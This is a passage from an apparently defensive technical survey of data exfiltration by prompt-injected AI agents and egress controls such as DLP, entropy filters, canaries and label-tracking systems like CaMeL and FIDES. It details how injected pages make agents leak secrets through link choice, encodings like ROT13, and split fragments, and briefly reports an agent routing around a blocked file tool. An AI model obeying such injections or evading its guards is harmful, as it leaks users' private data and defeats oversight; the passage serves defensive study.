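In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured several of these channels on four agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their attack puts a link on a page the agent is likely to read, without telling the agent to reveal anything. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers references on several topics. The agent opens whichever topic is most relevant to its user's question, and the site then offers narrower topics within it.

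In a test with four topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the researchers could identify the topic with 93.8% accuracy from which link the agent opened. Accuracy was 73.5% from the number of requests, 67.9% from their order and 58.6% from their timing. With 16 topics, accuracy from the choice of link fell to 50%. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, a fetch carried about 1.6 bits with four topics and only 1.0 with 16. So log₂ *N* is an upper limit, and a fetch can carry much less when the agent chooses links by meaning.

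Even so, about six or seven of these probes were enough to reconstruct most of the concepts in a user's question. Liang and colleagues scored the reconstructions by F1, which combines the share of recovered concepts that were correct with the share of true concepts that were recovered. The average was 0.89 out of 1, counting only the 94% of attempts in which the agent fell for the attack. Four existing defenses, including Spotlighting and a filter on tool inputs and outputs, each lowered the score by at most 0.03. They had little to flag because the agent was doing its user's task.

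Liang and colleagues did not test an exact-address rule. OpenAI's index would probably block their attack in its current form, because the attacker's site creates its pages during the attack. An attacker could instead publish a fixed set of topic pages in advance, but the attack would then be less precise.

The paper's own defense makes the agent's requests independent of which page it chooses to read. When the agent reads a page, the software downloads everything the page links to, and the agent picks from the local copies. If the software always opens all 36 letter pages, the attacker learns nothing from which ones it opened. In the experiments, this cut the score from 0.89 to 0.39 and required 4.3 times as many page fetches. Some information still leaked because the agent sometimes needed pages beyond the first batch. The software mixed those requests with random ones, which hid the true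 topics among false ones.

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, assumes that some leakage is unavoidable, because an agent that can choose whether to send a message can always convey one bit. Metere therefore proposes giving each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. Software estimates how many hidden bits each outgoing message could carry, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the budget runs out.

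Metere designed this for messages, but a developer could apply the same idea to fetches by counting log₂ *N* bits against the budget for each page fetched from a site with *N* indexed pages. However, honest browsing would count the same as theft. Each page of a 10,000-page technical manual would use 13.3 bits, so an agent reading the manual would use up its budget faster than one spelling out a password on a small blog. An attacker could also spread the pages over several sites, each with its own budget.

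### Asking the user

When an address is not in the index, OpenAI may let the user decide whether to fetch it. The user sees the address and a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user has some information that the software lacks, such as whether the task called for visiting this site. For example, a person who asked for a summary of the day's mail has good reason to refuse a request to an unfamiliar "compliance" service.

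The address itself is harder to judge. A user may recognise a name or an email address in it, but the data ShadowLeak encoded would have looked like a random string. Legitimate private links often contain random strings too, so that strangers can't guess them. These links are also likely to be missing from a public index, so many of the warnings will probably be about harmless addresses that look like leaks.

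OpenAI says that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. It cites no study, but Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, which fits that pattern. Instead of asking the user, OpenAI's software can tell the agent to find another source. This avoids the interruption but doesn't work when the user needs one particular page.

The warning also does not protect against the letter-by-letter method once the attacker's pages are in the index, because ChatGPT opens those pages without asking. If it did ask, the user would see a series of addresses, each standing for a single character, and would have to look at the whole series to notice the leak.

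dyb suggests asking about sites instead of single addresses. The agent could follow links freely on any site that the user had named in the conversation, and nowhere else. That means one decision per site, about something the user can understand. It would have stopped ZombieAgent, whose addresses came from a stranger's email. It would not protect someone who asked Claude to look at the coffee shop's website.

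## Inspecting what leaves, and the lessons of data loss prevention

Limits on destinations and addresses work without reading the data. They help much less when an agent has to email new people or fill in forms on sites that its developer could not list in advance. In those cases, a developer can use software to read each outgoing message and block any that contains private data. Companies have checked employees' email and uploads this way since the 2000s, a practice called data loss prevention (DLP).

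### How DLP recognises data

Microsoft's *information protection and governance* blog lists four kinds of detector in Purview, the company's DLP product: built-in data types such as card numbers, exact matching, document fingerprints and trained classifiers. DLP software can also read sensitivity labels or measure entropy, which is how random a string looks.

| Method | What the software looks for | What it misses |
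|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Digits in a known format that pass an arithmetic test | Data with no fixed format |
| Exact matching | Values from a list of the company's real records | Values that are not on the list, or that differ by one character |
| Document fingerprint | Overlap with the wording of a known document or form | The same content in new words |
| Trained classifier | Resemblance to example documents, such as contracts | Short extracts and unfamiliar kinds of document |
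| Sensitivity label | A tag that a person or program has attached to a file | Unlabelled files, and often text copied out of labelled ones |
| Entropy | Random-looking strings, as many passwords and keys are | Secrets made of ordinary words |

A checksum makes a pattern more precise. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit calculated from the others. To test a number, software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the resulting digits. The total for a genuine number is divisible by 10. One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a list of 1,000 order numbers of that length would produce about 100 false matches if the software checked nothing else. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so detectors usually look for nearby words such as "SSN".

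Exact matching avoids most of these errors, because an order number is unlikely to equal a real customer's card number. The operator has to supply the records to match against and keep them current. To avoid storing a second readable copy, the software usually keeps only hashes, which are scrambled versions that it can compare but not reverse. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so the software recognises only exact copies.

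### Built for careless staff

According to Microsoft, typical triggers for DLP include an employee emailing sensitive data outside the company, copying it to a USB stick or uploading it to an unauthorised site. The software checks the data, the action and the destination together, but not whether the employee means any harm. Most of these employees are careless or in a hurry, and a warning is often enough to stop them.

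Accuracy is harder to determine. In November 2026, Microsoft announced more precise versions of its 100 or so most widely used detectors, for release from January 2027, but gave no error rates for the old or new versions. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, advises security chiefs to retest their policies when the new detectors arrive, because the change could create unexpected blocks or gaps. A company's error rate therefore depends on its data and settings as well as on the product.

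Ramadan and colleagues provide a rough independent comparison. They used software to find private data in public web addresses, and about 12% of the hits they checked by hand were wrong. A larger share of hits would probably be wrong on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer secrets, and the figure doesn't include real secrets the software missed.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks

Like a careless employee, an agent that follows an injection has legitimate access to the data and unwittingly does harm by sending it through a channel the company allows. Because DLP does not depend on the sender's motive, it can stop the transfer even if nobody detects the injection. It can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an agent pasting a customer's card number into a web search.

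A careless employee sends data as it is, while an agent will change its form when it follows an attacker's instructions in a web page. It can translate a contract, summarise it, encode it or send it in pieces, all within seconds. An employee who wanted to evade DLP could do the same, but would have to think of the method and do the work, whereas the attacker gives the agent the method.

Paraphrased data is especially hard to detect because the outgoing text may share no string with the original. Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026), an opinion piece, gives reworded contracts and inferred salary ranges as examples of what pattern matching misses. A trained classifier or a language model might recognise a reworded contract, but because it would have to judge meaning, it would make the same kinds of error as an input filter.

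An agent also acts with its user's rights, which are often broader than anyone intended. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can still read confidential board papers because of a project group added three years earlier. The analyst might never have opened them, but Copilot can find them when asked about the latest quarter. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts are concerned about how much employees turn out to be allowed to see.

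These rights also make monitoring harder. Darinor points out that logs usually record an agent's actions under the user's name, so an investigator may see that Alice exported a report but not that an agent did it for her.

### Encoding the secret

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured how much encoding helps an attacker. An agent running gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given a made-up session token and a rule that the token could go to only one trusted host. The agent then read a web page that told it to add the token to an outgoing message as an "integrity signature". Some versions of the page asked for the token in plain text, and others asked for it in a disguised form. The agent took one action per trial, and mock tools recorded what it would have sent.

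The researchers tested two guards on outgoing calls. The literal guard blocked any call that sent the exact token to another host. The decoding guard removed separators and reversed several common encodings before making the same check. The table shows how often the token got out in 20 trials of each form of the token.

| Form of the token | No guard | Literal guard | Decoding guard |
|---|---|---|---|
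| Plain text | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of these six | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar shift of three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The literal guard blocked every plain-text leak and nothing else, so it lowered the average by only 6.7 points. The decoding guard stopped all six forms that its programmers had expected. It missed every leak encoded in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

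Rahman and Kim give the decoding guard's failure rate on the three unexpected encodings as 33.3%, but two of the three, base32 and the Caesar shift, leaked nothing even without a guard. When the researchers asked gpt-4o directly to encode the token, it always managed the Caesar shift and never managed base32. The base32 attack therefore probably failed because the model couldn't do the encoding, which a more capable model may be able to do. The Caesar shift attack seems to have failed because of how its page was worded. Wording mattered a great deal in these tests, with success rates for five paraphrases of the plain "signature" attack ranging from 0% to 100%.

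The guard could have caught this leak without decoding it, because ROT13 leaves digits unchanged and the token ended in "12345". A programmer could also add ROT13 decoding to the guard in minutes, but the attacker could switch to another code just as easily. A page could supply any of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) substitution alphabets. An agent with a sandbox, like Grok in Adversa AI's attack, could encrypt the data before sending it. If the page supplied a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, the guard could not recover the text.

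Rahman and Kim still see some value in the decoding guard, because an attacker who can no longer just reword the request has to use an unusual encoding, which is more conspicuous. A further control could flag any outgoing text the guard can't interpret. It would catch many encodings, but it would also flag session identifiers, compressed files and much of the other random-looking data in ordinary web traffic.

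The test was also easier for the guards than real use would be. They had the exact secret, it never appeared in harmless text, and the agent had no legitimate reason to send it anywhere, so false positives were almost impossible. Rahman and Kim note that a realistic test would need a secret made of ordinary words, or one that the agent may legitimately send to a second host.

They also did not test what an agent does after the guard refuses a call. In most products, the agent sees the refusal and tries again. To finish its task, it may reformat the data without prompting from the attacker, much as Gemini in Antigravity printed a file with a terminal command after its file-reading tool refused to open it. Developers can reduce this risk by ending the task after a block instead of returning an error that explains what the guard found.

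### Splitting the secret

An attacker can also have the agent send a secret in pieces, so that no single request contains all of it. Lan and colleagues tested this in 480 runs on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. In half the runs, the agent received hidden instructions to send an API key in one request. In the other half, the instructions were to split the key into four fragments and send them separately, numbered so the attacker could reassemble them.

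The share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 0.967 to 0.263. Splitting makes each request look less suspicious, but it is harder for a small model to carry out. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of single-request runs and 77% of split runs, averaged over the eight configurations. Lan and colleagues do not report how often all four fragments arrived, so it is unclear how often the attacker could have rebuilt the key.

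One of their other figures must be wrong. They define Leak@*k* as the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in any of the first *k* requests. A run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. Yet for split attacks, they report a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. The results for individual configurations agree with the Leak@1 figure, which suggests the error is in Leak@3 or in how they describe it. Either way, these numbers can't show how leakage builds up over several requests.

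Lan and colleagues also say that splitting gets past simple DLP. The claim is plausible, since a filter that matches whole keys won't catch a four-character fragment, but they ran their content filters only on unsplit attacks.

The paper's keyword filter blocked any address containing words such as "secret", "password" or "api_key". It stopped every attempt, but the sample key was SECRET_API_KEY_12345, and real keys rarely contain such words.

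The attacks on ChatGPT and Claude sent private data one letter per request, so a content filter would have found nothing private in any single request.

### What entropy can and cannot detect

Entropy rules are meant to catch secrets that match no known pattern. For a string in which character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the total, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A string that repeats one character scores zero. A string with *m* different characters scores at most log₂ *m*, which it reaches when all are equally common. Lan and colleagues set their filter to block any value longer than ten characters that scored above 4.0. Since log₂ 16 is 4, a string needs more than 16 different characters to trigger the rule.

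Hexadecimal text uses only 16 characters, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so a hexadecimal key of any length can never score above 4.0 bits. Many real keys are hexadecimal, and an attacker can ask the agent to convert any other secret into that form. Strings of 11 to 16 characters can't trigger the rule either, because they are too short to contain 17 different characters. Four-character fragments score at most 2 bits and are below the minimum length anyway.

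The sample key from the splitting experiment would have passed too. It has 20 characters, of which 16 are different. "E" and the underscore appear three times each and the other 14 once, so its entropy is

14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3) ≈ 3.85 bits.

The rule can also flag harmless text. Web addresses often replace each space with the three characters %20, and in that form a search for "cheap flights from london to barcelona in october" scores 4.02. The filter would block this search but let a hexadecimal key through.

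The experiment provides no evidence that the entropy filter works. None of the 30 runs with the filter had a leak, but the filter blocked nothing, because the agent never tried to send anything in those runs. Without defenses, the same agent tried to leak the key in every run. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a monitor is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about a filter that acts only after it has written a call.

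Developers can improve on a single threshold by setting a lower one for strings that contain only hexadecimal characters. The lower threshold would catch most long hexadecimal keys, but it would also flag the 40-character identifiers for versions of code, which coding agents routinely handle.

### Fake secrets and checks across requests

Operators can reduce false alarms by planting canary values, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A canary might be an invented customer in a database or a password in a file that no employee needs. If it appears in outgoing data, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

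A guard that searches outgoing text for canaries can miss an encoded canary, just as it can miss any other encoded secret. Rahman and Kim's test token was in effect a canary, and reversing it got it past the literal guard every time. A canary works better as a password that triggers an alarm when someone tries to log in with it. The attacker has to restore the original password to use it, so encoding or splitting it on the way out doesn't avoid the alarm.

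That alarm comes only after the data has left, and only if the attacker uses the canary. An injection can direct the agent to steal one specific item, such as the latest login code in the user's inbox, and such an attack will probably never touch a canary. An agent might also find the fake password during a legitimate task and try it, which would set off a false alarm.

Software has to examine several requests together to catch a secret that has been split across them. Lan and colleagues recommend this, along with limiting the number of requests per session, but tested neither. The software could store everything an agent has sent to each destination and search the combined text. An attacker could respond by padding the fragments with other text, changing their order or sending them to several hosts.

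Searching for fragments of a secret works better when an attacker sends the pieces out of order. Suppose an operator registers a random 20-character key made of letters and digits, and the software flags any four-character run that also occurs in the key. The key contains 17 such runs, out of about 14.8 million possible ones, so random text would produce a false match roughly once every 870,000 characters. For a 16-digit card number, random digits would produce one about every 770 digits. The method is therefore practical for long random keys but not for card numbers. If the attacker sends two characters at a time, the software has to match pairs, and false matches for the random key rise to about one every 200 characters. A simple encoding defeats the search altogether.

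Rahman and Kim treat splitting data across calls as an open problem, because a guard that checks calls one at a time can't guarantee anything about what several calls reveal together.

Microsoft's Insider Risk Management links events over time, looking for patterns such as unusual downloads followed by transfers to personal storage, and alerts an investigator. It can also tighten DLP rules automatically for a user who seems risky. This approach suits cases where an employee spends weeks copying files before leaving for a competitor. An agent hijacked by prompt injection may finish within a minute, before an investigator has read the alert, and reading many files may be normal for it.

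### DLP for AI assistants

Microsoft extended DLP to its assistants in 2025 and 2026. In March 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) described a policy that kept Copilot from using sensitive documents in its answers. In November, Microsoft began previewing a check on users' typed prompts, with general release scheduled for March and April 2026. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a similar check for agents that customers build on its Foundry platform. Microsoft's September roadmap included extending the policies to its Cowork agent, with general release planned for October.

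Most of these controls limit what the assistant may read or process, so they are not egress controls. They can still prevent theft, because the assistant can't leak a document it never opened. But they don't protect private data that the assistant is allowed to use.

One of Microsoft's rules does limit what leaves, by stopping Copilot from searching the outside web for any prompt that contains a card number or another selected data type. Microsoft specifies that the rule checks text the user types directly into the prompt, so it protects well against users who carelessly type in private data. It offers hardly any protection when an injection attack hijacks the assistant. In that case the user types something harmless, such as a request to summarise the day's mail, and the private data comes from the mailbox, which the rule does not check.

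The rules have other gaps. In the version Microsoft documented before its November 2026 announcements, DLP could not scan files that users uploaded with a prompt. The label rule did not cover calendar invitations or emails from before 1 January 2025. Copilot could still cite a labelled document that it was not allowed to read, and Bertram warns that the document's title may itself be sensitive. The SearchLeak attack on Copilot took only an email's subject line.

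Microsoft plans to close some of these gaps in previews from January 2027. DLP will then scan unlabelled files that Copilot retrieves, as well as attached and linked ones. On Windows computers, it will also check the tool calls of local agents, including Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot tools, and block those that contain sensitive information. The tool-call check is a full egress control because it inspects what the agent is about to send. It will still have to recognise the data, and Microsoft has not said how it will handle encoded or split text.

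An ordinary software bug can also stop a DLP rule from working. On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault that made Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reported that Copilot did this even where customers had DLP policies. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the bug affected messages in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft said nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, and released a fix to customers worldwide.

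The fault was in a rule about what the assistant may read, not in a check on outgoing data, and neither report describes data reaching an outsider. The main danger was that if a user's session had also contained an injection, an attacker could have tried to steal confidential mail that the company believed was inaccessible to the assistant.

### Which leaks content inspection stops

Content inspection is reliable when the data has a recognisable form and nobody is trying to disguise it. It can therefore catch many accidents, such as an agent putting a customer's bank details in a bug report or including a live API key in code it is about to publish. These accidents are common enough to justify the check even in a company that no attacker has targeted.

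It also stops attackers who copy an old attack without adapting it to the guard, provided the attack sends the secret in a form the guard can read. But ShadowLeak encoded the data to get the agent to send it, and that encoding would also have hidden the data from a simple filter. In Rahman and Kim's tests, gpt-4o leaked the token in every trial when it was reversed, but in only 40% of trials when it was plain. Attackers may therefore disguise data only to get the model to send it, and also get past a content filter they know nothing about.

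An attacker who knows about the filter needs only one encoding it can't decode, and can test candidates on a copy of the product before sending anything to a victim. Content inspection is still a sensible way to protect registered keys, card numbers and customer records, but operators should expect it to do little for plans, negotiations or medical histories, because an agent can reword them.

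## Deciding by where data came from

A content filter can miss a session token if the agent reverses or encrypts it before sending it. Provenance tracking avoids this by labelling the token when it enters the system and giving the same label to anything the agent makes from it. Before data leaves, software checks its label and ignores its text. Security researchers call the general method information-flow control.

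### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning gave the method its mathematical basis in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every value has a label, the labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and data may move only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. When a program combines two values, the result takes the least restrictive label that respects the limits on both. In a lattice, such a label always exists.

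For agents, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each value with the people who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. A text that draws on two values may be read only by people who may read both. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. The summary is trusted only if both documents are.

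Software checks the labels before each tool call, using two rules:

- **Trust:** a call with serious consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Secrecy:** a call that sends data may run only if everyone who can see the destination may read that data.

The secrecy rule alone doesn't stop an injection from hijacking the agent, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

### Why a language model blurs labels

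In an ordinary program, software can trace a total back to the two prices that went into it. Anything a language model writes may depend on anything in its context, so its output can't be traced this way. Costa and colleagues' basic design therefore makes the safe assumption that each response depends on every message the model has read, and gives the response the combined label of those messages.

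As a result, one untrusted email makes every later call untrusted, and one secret makes every later message secret. This is called label creep, an old problem in information-flow control that language models make much worse. The designs below differ mainly in how they keep labels from spreading.

### A planner and a reader

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as one solution in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model, the reader, processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Software stores the reader's answer under a name such as "$email-summary-1", which the planner can use to have the answer displayed without seeing it. A developer can also keep secrets away from the reader. Rahman and Kim recorded no leaks with a planner and reader split.

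*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The reader has to extract the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the planner's steps are all correct.

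### CaMeL runs the plan as code

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, adds labels to the planner and reader:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, in a restricted version of Python, before anyone reads outside data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
3. The reader's answers inherit the labels of the text it read.
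4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the address comes from notes that an attacker might have edited. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user, even if the address is genuine.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests also found strong security, but a much larger loss of task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, none of the attacks succeeded in 588 completed runs, but CaMeL finished only 37.5% of ordinary tasks with either model. With the policies off, it finished 67% and 71%. *SecureClaw*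 (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 97 tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49, failed 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and blocked 26. Better models should reduce the failures, but not necessarily the blocks, since many of the blocked tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data.

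The policies' benefit was harder to see in Garby and colleagues' results, where 617 of 622 attacks failed even with the policies off. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would contain, such as sending money during a request to summarise transactions. On this benchmark, most of the protection came from separating the planner from the reader. An attacker who knew about the separation would target values such as Bob's address, which only the policies protect.

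Researchers have since found ways to reduce this drawback. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before running any of it and report any step that breaks a policy to the planner, which can then try another plan. This covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The rest depend on facts that are available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can endorse untrusted data in advance by deciding that the task needs it before anyone reads it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of ordinary banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't prevent this kind of attack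 because the user has told the agent to follow the file's instructions.

### FIDES decides one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it receives any tool results. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the normal agent loop, so its planner can choose each step after the last one finishes. Software hides a tool result in a named variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can query a reader model about a hidden value, or open the variable, in which case the context takes on the value's label for the rest of the session.

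Consider how FIDES would handle the summarising agent and its session token:

1. The login tool returns the token. Software labels it as readable only by the user and the service that issued it, and stores it in a variable. The planner sees just the variable's name.
2. The planner fetches the page the user asked about. Its context is still trusted and public, so the software allows the call.
3. The page comes back with the label "untrusted", and the software puts it in a second variable.
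4. The planner asks the reader for a summary and passes the answer to the user without opening it. The hidden instruction may distort the summary, but it never reaches the planner.

Suppose the planner opens the page's variable at step 4 instead. The model reads the hidden instruction, follows it, and writes a call to fetch the attacker's address with the token attached. The software checks the token's label and blocks the call under the secrecy rule, because the attacker's server is not among the permitted readers. If the developer classes fetching as consequential, the trust rule also blocks the call, because the context now contains untrusted text.

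Labels also help when a single service hosts both private and public data. In Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, text from a private repository would have carried a label listing its few permitted readers. Anyone can read a public pull request, so the secrecy rule would have blocked posting the text there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that a sandbox that permits email will also permit an email full of stolen data.

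Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack template. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
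|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how label creep limits an agent. On the Slack tasks, the ordinary agent quickly read something untrusted and could then do very little. Hiding results in variables recovered some of the lost performance, but not on the travel tasks, where many tools may run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

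Fixed attack templates are a weak test of newer models. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, found that Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks without any label checks. The researchers therefore simulated a complete hijacking. Their agent, ELBA, reads outside data through subagents, and whenever a subagent received an injection, they replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text. Without label checks, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks on, none succeeded in 735 attempts per model, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

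This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. The policies still have to cover the harms that matter, and Zhou and colleagues tested only the Slack tasks.

### RTBAS masks what the agent doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model usually needs only part of its context for the next step. Before each response, a screener picks out the relevant passages. Software combines only those passages' labels and masks anything in the context with a label more restrictive than the combined one. The agent then writes its tool call from what remains, and if the call breaks a policy, the software asks the user.

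The screener is either a language model acting as judge or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. An attacker may be able to fool either version, but that doesn't cause a leak. If the screener wrongly leaves out the session token, the software masks the token and the agent can't send it. If it wrongly includes the attacker's page, the agent's next call becomes untrusted. These mistakes lead to failed tasks or extra questions for the user.

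On GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke its policies. Under attack, the agent completed less than 1% fewer tasks with the judge and 3% fewer with the neural network. Without an attack, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. Completion again fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because they often require acting on text from unknown websites. The tests skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user, so the agent would complete more tasks if users approved the legitimate calls. The judge also roughly doubled the time and tokens that the banking tasks took.

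Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 further tasks to test how often RTBAS interrupts people. Asking the user to confirm every tool call was unnecessary in 30% of these tasks. With the judge, unnecessary requests fell to 8%, though in 11% of tasks it masked private data when user confirmation was needed.

### The Rule of Two

All of these designs require a developer to label individual values. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that applies to a whole session. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

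- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

These are close to Willison's three conditions for theft, but C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

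The summarising agent has all three. Its developer could remove B by opening the page in a new session without the token, or restrict A by accepting only pages from trusted authors. To restrict C, the developer could limit the agent to addresses it did not write itself, which is what Meta suggests for a travel assistant, though the agent can still leak a little through its choice of address.

An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches on the open web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is label tracking with a single label for the whole session. Once the agent has read something untrusted, the software treats everything it does as untrusted.

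A team can apply the rule in an afternoon, without changing how its model works. But the rule treats a harmless email the same as a dangerous one in the same session, either forbidding both or requiring a person to review both. Meta expects that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as agents that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Input defense or egress control?

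In provenance tracking, software labels data as it comes in, but the check that stops a leak is an egress control, because it happens outside the model, just before a tool call. The labelling differs from input filtering because a label depends only on the data's source, while an input filter has to recognise a suspicious passage. An honest web page and a malicious one get the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting the injection.

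Separating the planner from the reader is an input defense, because it keeps hostile text away from the model that can act. FIDES's tests show that this separation and label checks can each work alone. No attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with label checks or, even with the checks off, against a stripped-down planner that could never open its variables.

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES combine an input defense with an egress control. Both defenses depend on the same labels, so a wrong label can defeat both. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests of RTBAS, the software had labelled the text containing the injection as written by the user, so RTBAS did not track it.

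### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Many useful requests don't specify all the steps. If a user says "deal with today's to-do list", the agent can't plan until it has read the list. Costa and colleagues estimate that the right sequence of tool calls depends on the data in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but in at most 10% of its other tasks.

Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks contain too few of these tasks, which makes defenses that isolate the planner look more practical than they are. They tested eight defenses on AgentPI, a benchmark of such tasks, and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some of the defenses that control an agent's actions refused early, and others cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

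As a compromise, FIDES lets a planner get a restricted answer from the reader. A planner that has to schedule any meetings requested by email can get a yes-or-no answer on whether an email requests one. The answer is untrusted, but it gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy may let the planner see it. The planner then has the reader extract the date and names into a variable and passes that to the calendar tool. An attacker can cause a false appointment but can't make the planner do anything else. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so there is no measure of how many more tasks the planner could complete with them.

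Stepwise planning can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer's screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. The separation did not stop every attack. A fake cookie banner could still mislead the model that read the screen, even though the plan was sound.

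According to Willison, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists CaMeL's approach among six patterns for safer agents. The paper says general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommends building more limited agents.

### What an observer can infer

FIDES guarantees that secret data does not directly enter a call that outsiders can see. This guarantee does not cover what outsiders can infer from which calls the agent makes, or when. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret.

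ZombieAgent leaked private data through ChatGPT's choice among ready-made addresses that the attacker supplied. FIDES's secrecy rule checks the labels on a call's arguments. Addresses from an attacker aren't secret, so the rule would allow the fetch even if a secret had determined which one the model chose. The trust rule would block the fetch only if the developer had classed fetching as a consequential action.

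CaMeL is designed to track decisions as well as data, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. The program can then email an outsider whenever "rich" is true. An attacker would still have to get the planner to write such a program, which is difficult because the planner does not read outside text.

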